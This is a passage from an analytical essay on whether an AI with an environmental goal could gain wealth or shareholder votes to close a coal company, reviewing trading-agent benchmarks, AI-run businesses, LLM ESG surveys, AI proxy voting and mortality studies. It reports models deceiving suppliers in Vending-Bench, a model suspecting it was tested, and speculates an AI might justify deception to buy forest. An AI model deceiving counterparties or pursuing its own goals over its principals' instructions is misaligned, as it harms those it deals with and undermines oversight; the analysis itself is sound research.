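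An AI with an environmental goal could do a lot without being a legal person. A fund could let it manage a portfolio in the fund's name, and a willing human could hold property for it, as Ayrey does for Truth Terminal. A ban on AI ownership would leave both arrangements legal. Ohio's ban on AI in decision-making roles might apply to the fund, but probably not if a human manager signed each decision the AI drafted.

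## Tests of whether AI agents can make money in markets

A fund has little reason to let an AI manage its portfolio unless the AI makes money, and an AI investing for itself would have to make a lot of it. Truth Terminal got rich through publicity, which few AI systems could repeat. The alternative is to start with a modest sum and invest it well.

### How fast a fortune would have to grow

The time it takes to turn $1 million into $1 billion is

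years = ln(1,000)/ln(1 + r),

where r is the yearly return and ln is the natural logarithm. At 7%, a plausible return for a fund that tracks the whole market, it takes 102 years. At 20% it takes about 38 years, and at 60% about 15. Both of the higher rates have precedents. Berkshire Hathaway, the company Warren Buffett built, averaged about 20% a year for six decades. Medallion, a fund that trades by computer, averaged 66% before fees between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). Very few other investors have come close to either.

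If Calder Ridge's value rises as fast as the market, an AI that keeps its money in an index fund never gets closer to affording it. The AI can catch up only by earning alpha, which means returns above the market's. If it started with $1 million and beat the market by 10% every year, it would need about 80 years to catch up with a company that starts at $2 billion and grows with the market.

### Telling skill from luck

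The most careful test of whether AI agents have any alpha is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), which ran six large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, on a benchmark called rta-bench-1. Each agent starts with a simulated $100,000 and trades the shares of 56 large American companies, holding at most ten at a time. After every fifth trading day, it receives prices, indicators and recent headlines and places orders, which go through at the next morning's prices, with trading costs. The 91 runs, including repeats, covered the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and 2020, when shares crashed and recovered.

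Hindsight can easily make such a replay look profitable. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good company news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines carried only a date, because the test treated evening news as if it were available before the market closed that afternoon. When the test used each headline only from the minute it was published, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The models may also have memorized what happened. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the right direction 75% of the time when asked, without any data, how particular shares had moved in 2022. Most of the agents therefore traded each period both with real names and with the names and dates hidden.

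To separate skill from the general movement of the market, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to the equation

return above Treasury bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise.

The four b's measure the agent's exposure to the whole market and to three common investing styles, which favour small companies, fast-growing companies and shares that have recently done well. Suppose shares return 12% more than Treasury bills, and an agent with half its money in shares earns 7% more than bills. If it has no exposure to the three styles, the market explains 6 percentage points, which anyone could have earned by putting half their money in an index fund. The remaining 1 point is alpha.

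A second test compares the agents' choices with random ones. Wang replaced the share in each of 9,101 purchases and sales with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. Runs without skill would land at the 50th percentile of the random results on average. The comparison matters because the 56 companies later proved successful. Holding equal amounts of all of them in 2020 would have earned 40.1%, against 17.2% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index.

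None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. Exposure to the market and to investing styles explained a median of 78% of the return, and the agents' choices ranked only at the 54th percentile on average. Seven runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, while four or five would be expected in each by chance.

A year of returns is so noisy that a single run would need an alpha of about 14% to be statistically significant, so one run could miss the 10% alpha in the Calder Ridge example. The average alpha across all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. But an average can hide one good model among several poor ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best alpha in the runs with hidden names, at about 1.6%, but three runs are far too few to distinguish that from zero.

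The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A textbook trend-following rule earned more than every agent in both 2020 and 2026.

They were much better at following instructions. When GPT-5.6 Luna was told to keep at least 30% in cash if markets looked uncertain, it cut its shareholdings in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points. An agent like this could probably carry out a fund's policy of avoiding coal, even if it could not find a profitable strategy of its own.

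The six models were small or mid-sized and did not include the strongest of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The six had no tools, long-term memory or private data. An edge is hard to find in the shares of large American companies because so many investors follow them, and the share prices of smaller companies react more slowly to news.

### Larger models and other markets

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 300 leading Chinese shares. The agents had tools for looking up data but could not see company names or dates. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the Chinese index rose 36.9%. Five of the ten models beat it, and the best gained 85.3%.

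To see whether those returns reflected skill, Zhu and colleagues split them into the parts due to the market, to investing styles and, as the remainder, to the choice of shares. Nine of the ten models lost money on their choice of shares. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, gained 0.2 percentage points in more than two years. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest total return, but its choice of shares lowered that return by about 15 percentage points. The larger models lacked alpha, as the smaller ones did, although the models had only prices and trading volumes to work with.

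Short trials with live prices avoid the problem of memory, but luck matters more in them. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week contest with simulated money that began in November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while SPY gained about 4.3%. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a University of Hong Kong trial in live currency markets, in which a DeepSeek model lost 15.1% and Alibaba's Qwen gained 9.9%. Neither trading more often nor taking more risk reliably raised returns in that trial. Currencies and shares may require different skills, but DeepSeek's models have not shown a dependable edge, since one came first in the shares contest and another finished far behind in the currency trial.

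Options, contracts whose value depends on the later price of a share, give an agent more ways to profit. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on trading options, using data from 2025. On options that expired the same day, three models made small average gains with a nominal trading cost, but these gains disappeared with a realistic cost of half a cent per contract.

### Agents that trade for their users

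*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins with users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The median account lost about half its value, and only 16.2% made a profit. Users still withdrew 92% as much cryptocurrency as they had deposited, so some accounts must have done much better than the median.

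Making money in this market was unusually hard. Each trade cost 2.3%, so a coin had to rise by almost 5% for an agent to buy and sell it without a loss. The organisers also periodically eliminated the weakest coin.

The same company's next fleet of agents paid much lower fees and still lost money. From June 2026, several hundred agents used borrowed money to enlarge their bets on prices, mostly in simulated accounts. By late July they had lost $217,000, and they would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In a four-day comparison in August, 41% of their trades made money, compared with 50% for human amateurs on the same exchange. The simulation left out some real costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse.

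Much of this reflects how the company and its users set up the agents. The agents' typical leverage was the same in calm and volatile markets, and depended largely on a risk setting that the user chose. When Barton and colleagues gave 416 of the recorded situations to several leading models, they could not find a difference in the quality of the models' decisions, so a better model might not have improved the agents' results.

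Professional traders also doubt that agents will replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in this conclusion, but both reasons would apply even to an agent that was good at picking shares. An AI suspected of caring more about forests than about returns would be a clear example of the rogue-agent risk.

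### A paper account that beat the index

One paper appears to contradict these results. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models analyse news and the economy while fixed rules choose and weight the shares. The system's simulated account gained 34.5% between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4% for SPY. At the simulated account's rate of growth, $1 million would become $1 billion in about 11 years.

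The language models did not contribute to that gain, because the account ran on the system's fallback rules throughout. Those rules bought about ten stocks that had recently risen, a momentum strategy that needs no AI. The account also fell 26.8% from its highest point, compared with 6.3% for SPY, and earned less than SPY for the risk it took. Jia and colleagues later reconstructed what the system would have done with its language models switched on. These versions beat the index, but so did the version without them, and holding 5% in cash worked about as well as letting a model decide how much to hold.

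Published claims that AI agents trade profitably have similar gaps. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully dealt with the timing of information, the models' memory, the selection of shares, trading costs, or the habit of testing many versions and reporting the best. One system picked its shares partly by how much news they would receive during the test, which no investor could have known beforehand. These gaps do not prove that the reported profits were false, but they leave little reason to trust them over the results of rta-bench-1.

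### Businesses run by AI agents

An AI could instead earn money by running a business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of the newest models by Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents run businesses. Starting on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five new businesses without human help. The businesses had $1,000 apiece, along with bank accounts and websites. All 15 lost money. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but made no sales.

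In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a business called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and another called Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. Many businesses that later succeed would also have lost money in their first three days, so the test is weak evidence of what these models could earn in a year. It also banned unsolicited sales messages, which a less scrupulous agent might have sent.

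Simulations cover longer periods and look far more promising. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. It could not keep growing its money at that rate, because one machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

Some of these profits came from cheating. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A rule against physically harming people would not forbid either tactic, so an AI with an environmental goal might justify such tactics on the grounds that the profits could buy forest.

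The most capable model does not always earn the most. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in the simulation, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It also suspected that it was in a test, so its score may understate what it could earn from a business it believed was real.

Andon Labs has also opened physical businesses managed by AI. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café, run by an agent named Mona, as a success after two weeks. Strong early sales don't show that the café was profitable, and curiosity about an AI manager may explain some of them. In September the company's San Francisco shop had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The same article mentions an AI-run vending machine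 that went bankrupt after journalists persuaded it to give away its stock. A coal company that knew an AI was trying to buy it would have a stronger motive than the journalists did to look for such weaknesses.

### Why a larger fortune grows more slowly

Even an AI that could reliably beat the market would do so by a smaller percentage as its wealth grew. At any moment, only a few owners of a share are willing to sell at the current price. A large buyer soon runs out of them and has to offer more. Other traders may notice the demand, suspect that the buyer knows something, and raise their own prices. Similarly, a large seller pushes the price down.

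The trading costs in rta-bench-1 include a common approximation of this effect:

price movement = daily volatility × √(order size/average daily trading volume).

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. Suppose it is 2% for Calder Ridge, whose shares change hands at a rate of $20 million a day. Buying $200,000 of shares, 1% of the daily volume, raises the price paid by 0.2%. Now suppose the AI has found a reason to expect the share to gain 1%. Counting only the cost of buying,

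- a $200,000 purchase earns $1,600
- a $2.2 million purchase earns about $7,400
- a $5 million purchase earns nothing.

No purchase earns more than the middle one, so an AI with $1 billion would make no more from this discovery than an AI with $3 million. The richer AI would need hundreds of equally good ideas at once to keep growing at the same rate. Wang's agents never faced this limit because their accounts were small and the benchmark capped each order at 1% of daily volume.

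Dividing the money among copies of the AI would not help if they all bought the same things. During the memecoin trial, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. Rival investors using the same model would also tend to find the same opportunities, and their purchases would use up the profit.

Medallion shows how much money exceptional skill can make. Zuckerman reports that its managers limited the fund to around $10 billion and regularly paid out profits because they did not think their methods would work as well with more money. Its trading profits still exceeded $100 billion over three decades. An AI that made as much could buy Calder Ridge many times over, but it would have only about a fifteenth of the $1.5 trillion needed to buy the seven largest Western oil companies. Steering a fund manager's votes would not require that much money.

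## Surveys of AI models' environmental preferences and their use in investing and voting

A language model that advised a fund manager on shareholder votes would have influence even if it was bad at trading. The direction of that influence would depend on how the model judges environmental questions, which researchers have begun to measure. In 2026, some large fund managers started using AI in their voting.

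### How models answered two investor surveys

Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, gave language models questions from two surveys written for people. Alex Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter surveyed managers of share funds around the world. Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed American customers of Vanguard, with about 2,000 replies in each of six rounds between 2021 and 2023.

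Li and Yu describe a panel of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, although their results list twelve versions. They told each model to answer as a fund manager or an ordinary American investor, depending on the survey. They collected 100 answers to each question from each model, using settings that kept randomness low.

| Question | People | Average of models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
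|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six drivers of a company's value (1 = most important) | 5.01 | 4.63 | 5.23 | 6.00 |
| Financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions (0–4) | 2.50 | 3.41 | 2.78 | 2.00 |
| Financial importance of ecological impacts (0–4) | 2.23 | 3.16 | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| Expected returns of companies with good environmental and social records (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
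| Would accept no loss of return to improve a company's record | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Main reason for ESG investing is that "it is the right thing to do" | 24% | 61% | 93% | 100% |
| Very or extremely concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the models gave greener answers than people did to every question. The gap was widest on environmental matters and nearly zero on the treatment of suppliers, which the models rated at 2.36 and the fund managers at 2.31. Vanguard's customers expected ESG funds to earn 5.2% a year and the whole market 7.1%. The models' average forecasts were 6.6% and 6.8%, which implied almost no financial penalty for investing in ESG funds.

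No model refused every sacrifice of return, but the sacrifices they accepted were small. In 47% of answers, the model would tolerate a loss of 1–10 basis points a year, and in 17% a loss of 11–50. In the other 35%, the model said no sacrifice was necessary. No model accepted a loss of more than 50 basis points, although 3% of the fund managers did. For Calder Ridge, 10 basis points of its $2 billion value is $2 million a year, which might pay to capture some of the methane from its mines, whereas closing the company would cost its shareholders their whole investment.

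### Why a tilt in answers is not a goal

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Most versions chose the same motive for ESG investing all 100 times, so the 61% mainly reflects how many versions chose ethics rather than protection against climate risk. Repeating a question 100 times with little randomness adds little information, so the 1,200 answers are closer to twelve observations.

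Some of the newest models in the study also showed less of a tilt. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked environmental and social performance lower than the fund managers did, and rated ecological impacts, including damage to biodiversity, as slightly less important financially. But both still expected higher returns from companies with good records than the managers did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, rated most environmental matters higher than its predecessor had. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the tilt has continued to shrink.

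Role-play makes the answers harder to interpret. When playing fund managers, all the models predicted that companies with good records would outperform others. When playing ordinary investors, seven of the eleven that gave figures predicted that ESG funds would underperform the market. Real fund managers and ordinary investors had disagreed in the same way, which suggests that the models were partly imitating the people they were playing. But when Li and Yu removed the roles for four OpenAI models, the answers became greener, with the average rank of environmental and social performance rising from 4.53 to 3.60. Role-play therefore did not create the tilt in those models, though Li and Yu did not include GPT-5 in this check.

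The models' preferences can also depend on details that would not matter to an agent with a settled goal. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research in which models' choices between two investments changed with the order of the options. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that preferences for particular industries varied considerably between models, so models that agree about the climate may still disagree about which companies to own.

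The main limitation of Li and Yu's survey is that the answers have no consequences for the model. To show that it had an environmental goal, an AI would have to favour nature repeatedly, without anyone raising the subject, and even when doing so conflicted with its instructions. Li and Yu's questions don't test for this. Their results are better evidence of what a model would tell someone who asked for investment advice, which matters if enough people ask.

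### What changed when analysts used AI

Li and Yu also looked for the tilt in the work of stock analysts, who advise investors to buy, hold or sell shares. They collected 36,018 reports that 19 brokerages published in 2023 and 2024. They could match 32,516 of these, by 811 analysts, to recommendations the same analysts had made before and after. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 105 reports by 59 analysts.

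About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 36% of the others. The companies an analyst recommended buying had an average ESG score from the ratings firm MSCI of 4.17 before the analyst's first flagged report and 4.52 after it. Scores from another firm, LSEG, showed a weaker rise.

Li and Yu then compared each recommendation with the consensus of other analysts, on a five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy. Their estimates imply that

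change in optimism after adopting AI = 0.079 × MSCI score − 0.41.

The change is a rise of 0.1 steps for a company with a score of 6.5, near the top of the sample, and a fall of 0.25 steps for one with a score of 2, near the bottom. The fall is as large as if one analyst in four had moved from "hold" to "sell". If Calder Ridge had a score that low, AI would have made analysts slightly more pessimistic about it.

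These results depend on very few reports. Li and Yu chose Pangram because it can keep false alarms to 0.5% or less. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag about 163 of 32,516 human-written reports, more than the 105 it flagged. The true rate may be much lower, but passages about sustainability are often formulaic, and a detector might mistake them for AI writing.

The analysts also chose whether and when to use AI. Comparing analysts with their own earlier work removes fixed differences between them, but an analyst might have started using AI and become interested in sustainability at the same time. Some may have used AI specifically to write the ESG part of a report. MSCI's score also covers social matters and governance, so a preference for high scores does not necessarily reflect concern for nature.

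### AI systems that recommend votes

Many investors buy voting advice from proxy advisers. The largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), publishes guidelines for different kinds of proposal. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) tested whether a language model could give such advice. They gave Meta's Llama the text of shareholder proposals from 2009 to 2021, with the sponsor's argument and the board's reply, and asked for a recommendation. Its recommendations matched ISS's 71.7% of the time. Adding ISS's guidelines raised the match rate only to 75%.

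Part of the reason is that many of the guidelines call for a case-by-case judgment. By 2021, nearly 45% did, up from less than 15% in earlier years, and the model agreed with ISS least often on those. If a fund manager gave a model similarly loose instructions, the model's own leanings could influence its votes. Lee and Souther also found that when the model supported an environmental or social proposal, the company tended to have more environmental or social incidents the following year. Some of the model's support may therefore reflect real risks.

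By contrast, a different kind of AI, described in *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026), opposed environmental and social proposals more often than ISS or Glass Lewis, the second-largest proxy adviser, did. The researchers trained this machine-learning system to maximise companies' market value. It learned from past share-price movements around close votes, predicted how the price would move if a new proposal passed and if it failed, and recommended whichever outcome looked more profitable. When the outcome of a close vote matched its recommendation, the share price did about one percentage point better over three days.

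This doesn't contradict Li and Yu, because Bakker and colleagues' system is not a language model and had no articles about climate change to learn from. But it means a fund manager who replaces proxy advisers with AI could end up casting fewer green votes.

### AI at the fund managers

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management division said it would stop using proxy advisers for American votes. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) reports that the division replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI platform that collects and analyses data from 3,000 annual company meetings. According to Particle News' *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisers With In-House AI for US Shareholder Votes*, the platform provides this analysis to the division's portfolio managers, so it advises people rather than voting by itself. Wells Fargo has also adopted AI voting tools. No public test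 appears to show how either firm's system evaluates environmental proposals.

A tilt could influence such votes even if everyone wanted only to make money. Suppose a portfolio manager asks an AI whether capturing more methane would raise Calder Ridge's long-term value. A model that considers emissions financially very important is more likely to say yes, and the manager could then vote for the proposal in good faith. The Exxon campaign also won fund managers' votes with a financial argument. A model that openly recommended losing money to protect a forest would be much easier to catch, because the manager has a duty to clients.

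Proxy advisers' record gives some idea of how much voting advice can matter. *Staying Alive*, by Carter, Carlock and colleagues, found that at S&P 500 companies' 2026 annual meetings, environmental proposals backed by the proxy adviser ISS received 30 percentage points more support than those it opposed. Not all of that gap is due to ISS's influence, since it may back proposals that investors would have liked anyway. The comparison also rests on only two backed proposals out of 34.

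Even an influential adviser would have had few chances to help nature through shareholder proposals in 2026. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that the number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell by 47% from 2025. No environmental proposal won a majority in either year. Votes on directors might give an AI more influence because they take place every year and directors can lose their seats.

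### An AI representative for each shareholder

AI could also vote on behalf of the savers whose money a fund invests. Some funds already let savers choose a voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible joined Vanguard's pilot programme. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered this choice in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Randall also reports that more than 400,000 shareholders had enrolled.

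Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each saver an AI representative. It would learn the saver's views from questionnaires or interviews, predict how the saver would vote on each proposal, and explain its decisions so that the saver could correct them. The fund would then calculate

support = Σ v(i) × p(i),

where v(i) is saver i's share of the fund's money and p(i) is the predicted probability that saver i supports the proposal. The fund could split its votes in proportion to the result or cast them all with the majority.

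Suppose a fund with 8 million Calder Ridge shares has three savers, who own 50%, 30% and 20% of it. The AI estimates their chances of supporting a new limit on mining at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Weighted by ownership, support is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 46%. If the model's bias adds 0.1 to each prediction, support rises to 56%. This switches about 800,000 votes if the fund splits its votes in proportion to support, and all 8 million if it votes every share with the majority.

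The proposal's more ambitious version would predict how savers would vote if they had time to study the question. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *From Delegates to Trustees* how much difference this could make in political votes. They invented 100 American voters and asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic to vote on their behalf. An average of 75% supported restricting carbon emissions when the models predicted what each person would choose, but support rose to nearly 100% when the models judged what would serve each person's long-term interests.

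Experts largely agree that emissions should fall, so that change could be an improvement. But the models also moved towards their own default positions on questions on which experts disagree. For example, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they agreed. Whether to close Calder Ridge depends on how someone weighs forests against jobs, and an AI acting in savers' supposed long-term interests could easily replace their answer with its own.

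### Why copies of a model could vote alike

Suppose 20 fund managers each hold 2% of Calder Ridge, and each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal to cancel its planned mine. If they decide independently, there is less than a 1% chance that at least 16 of them will support it. If all 20 follow the same model and it slightly favours the proposal, 40% of the company's shares will be voted in support. This could happen without the model owning any shares or the managers agreeing to vote together.

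A small tilt has this effect only when a decision is close. A model that slightly favours the environment would still oppose closing a profitable company if its instructions were to maximise returns. Managers who used different models, or gave the same model different instructions, would agree less often. Li and Yu found that models from three continents gave similar answers about the climate, which suggests that switching developers might not remove a tilt entirely.

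Fund managers already vote alike to some extent because many of them follow ISS, so a shared model might replace one source of agreement with another. But a model's environmental preferences can change between versions without anyone deciding to change a voting policy. GPT-4o rated the financial importance of ecological impacts at 3.00 and GPT-5 rated it at 2.03, so a fund that upgraded from GPT-4o to GPT-5 might have started giving less weight to those impacts.

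Companies can also try to influence the models. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predicts that boards and activists will write their arguments to appeal to language models. Calder Ridge's board could test hundreds of versions of its reply to a proposal on a widely used model and publish the most persuasive one. If many funds used that model, that one reply could win over all of them.

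### The executive order on proxy advisers

The US government has objected to this kind of influence when it comes from proxy advisers. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against their alleged promotion of "radical politically-motivated agendas", as quoted by LexBlog. The order directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to review whether proxy advisers should have to register, according to ESG Dive. Sullivan & Cromwell reports that the Federal Trade Commission must also investigate whether they compete unfairly.

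That January, Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, gave the main argument for acting. In the speech *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Daly said that proxy advisers had gained influence over companies "without having to buy a single share of stock". But Daly also recommended AI as a way for fund managers to cope with the volume of votes. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports Daly's condition that AI should not replace human judgment.

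If many managers followed that advice and chose the same few models, influence over votes could become as concentrated as before. Rules for proxy advisers might not apply, because an in-house system like Proxy IQ doesn't sell advice to anyone. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices* describes another idea under discussion, which is to treat investors who vote in lockstep with a proxy adviser as a group. American law requires a group to disclose its holdings once they exceed 5% of a company. The same reasoning could extend to managers who follow one model, but according to the article, the industry will probably challenge any such rule.

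Daly has also encouraged fund managers to vote less often. Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) quotes Daly's view that not voting makes sense in many situations, including for some index funds. If large index funds abstained, the remaining votes would count for more. An AI's 5% stake in Calder Ridge would carry 5% of the votes cast if all shares were voted, but 10% if only half were.

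The SEC is making it easier for boards to collect votes from small shareholders, who normally vote only about 30% of their shares. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, describes letters from September 2026 that let companies offer these shareholders a standing instruction to follow the board's recommendations. Under guidance issued in October, a company may also, with certain caveats, let them follow somebody else's recommendations, conceivably an AI's. But companies do not have to offer an alternative, and Calder Ridge's directors would be unlikely to offer one that might lead to votes for closing its mines.

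## Studies of the harm done when economic activity is restricted

An AI that won enough votes could close Calder Ridge's mines without violence. Some of the miners would probably still die earlier than they otherwise would have, and so might some customers who struggled to pay for more expensive power. But burning coal also kills people, so a closure can prevent more deaths than it causes. Researchers have estimated both the deaths caused and the deaths prevented, though seldom in the same study.

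### Death rates after losing a job

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) follows men in Pennsylvania who kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counts a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had fallen at least 30% below its peak. It uses death records up to 2006 to compare displaced men with similar men who were not displaced.

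In the first years after losing their jobs, men died at 1.5 to 2 times the expected rate. Twenty years later, their death rate was still 10–15% higher than expected. If that gap lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0–1.5 years of life. Only about 4 in 1,000 of all the men in the study died each year between 1987 and 1993, so doubling that rate means about 4 more deaths a year per 1,000 men. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little or no increase, perhaps because they could soon draw pensions.

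Firms might lay off their least healthy workers, which would produce the same pattern even if job loss were harmless. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to lay off cannot affect that comparison, and the results were consistent with the original ones.

The estimates may be too high for other times and places. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and Americans who lose their jobs often lose health insurance too. In European studies, deaths rose for up to four years after job loss in Sweden but did not rise in Finland. Coal miners might also benefit from leaving a dangerous job, although most would probably rather have kept it.

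The economist Christopher Ruhm found that death rates tend to fall during recessions, which seems to contradict the evidence of harm. But most people keep their jobs in a recession. They may work fewer hours for a while and have more time to look after themselves, without losing much income over their lives. Calder Ridge's miners would be in the position of the displaced men in Pennsylvania, who went on working but for 15–20% less pay in the long run.

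### Heating prices and winter deaths

Closing mines or power stations can also make energy more expensive. In *The Mortality Effects of Winter Heating Prices*, Chirakijja, Jayachandran and Ong (2023) studied how heating costs affect death rates. About 58% of American households heat their homes with natural gas and 30% with electricity. Between 2000 and 2010 the price of gas rose and then fell sharply, while electricity prices changed much less. If heating costs affect health, counties that rely on gas should have had relatively more winter deaths when gas was expensive than when it was cheap.

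A 10% increase in the price of heating raised winter deaths by about 0.3%. Gas became 42% cheaper relative to electricity between 2005 and 2010, which by this estimate prevented 12,500 deaths a year. Heating prices had almost no effect on deaths in warmer months, so some other difference between the counties is less likely to explain the result. The extra deaths came mainly from heart and lung disease, and they were not just deaths brought forward by a few weeks.

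People who faced higher prices turned the heating down and still paid more. The effect on deaths was larger in counties with many poor households.

Much of the fall in gas prices came from a boom in shale gas, which also displaced coal in power stations, so Americans got cheaper heating and cleaner air at the same time. An AI that closed coal mines might not bring both benefits, because power stations that switched from coal to gas would push up the price of gas.

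### Deaths under economic sanctions

Sanctions restrict much more of an economy than closing one company, so they are a better guide to what a very broad boycott might do. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It controlled for factors such as income and war, and gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. Sanctions raised deaths among children under five by about 9% and among people aged 60–80 by about 2%. Sanctions can cause deaths by reducing the tax revenue that pays for public health care and the foreign currency that pays for imported food and medicine.

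The study attributes 564,258 deaths a year (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677) between 2012 and 2021 to sanctions that the United States or the European Union imposed without the United Nations. This toll is similar to some estimates of annual war deaths, including civilians.

The main difficulty in measuring the harm from sanctions is that governments usually impose them on countries already in trouble. Rodríguez and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths before sanctions began, and the effect on infants grew the longer sanctions lasted. They also used countries' votes at the UN to predict which would face sanctions, since the United States and Europe rarely sanction countries that vote as they do. This method works only if a government's foreign policy is unrelated to the country's death rate except through sanctions, and governments hostile to the West may also manage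 their economies badly. Most of the results held when the researchers controlled for economic policy.

The effect of American financial sanctions on Venezuela is difficult to isolate. Weisbrot and the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued in 2019 that the sanctions had increased deaths there from August 2017. Brookings' *Impact of the 2017 sanctions on Venezuela* replied that most of the fall in living standards came before the sanctions.

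The headline total could be badly wrong even if the average effect is right, because it also depends on treating sanctions as either present or absent. The total equals 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, which implies about 16 million deaths a year there, more than a quarter of the world's total. A mild measure against a very populous country therefore adds far more deaths to the estimate than a harsh one against a small country.

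Researchers disagree about which sanctions do the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues detected no effect from UN sanctions. *Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found the reverse pattern in 98 poorer countries, with UN sanctions shortening life expectancy by 1.2–1.4 years and American ones by 0.4–0.5 years. Cross-country studies have little data to settle such questions. A typical one covers about 100 economies, whereas studies of jobs or health often cover tens of thousands of people, according to *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (2023).

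Studies of single countries have not settled how much harm sanctions do either. Iran has faced some of the longest and widest sanctions in the world, but *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) finds no clear break in the country's life expectancy that matches them. Majdzadeh suspects that families and the health system absorbed much of the damage through higher costs and interrupted treatment. For Iraq in the 1990s, *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one estimate of 380,000–480,000 additional deaths of young children from the Gulf War and sanctions, and another of at most 68,000 over a slightly shorter period. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the survey behind the most widely quoted figures.

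Even so, most of the evidence suggests that these restrictions do harm. In a systematic review, *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (2023), 21 of the 27 studies with usable data found consistently bad effects, although many had weak designs. Cutting off aid seems to be dangerous too. According to Think Global Health, *The impact of aid sanctions on maternal and child mortality, 1990–2019* (Gibson, Wise and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised infant mortality by 3.1% and maternal mortality by 6.4%.

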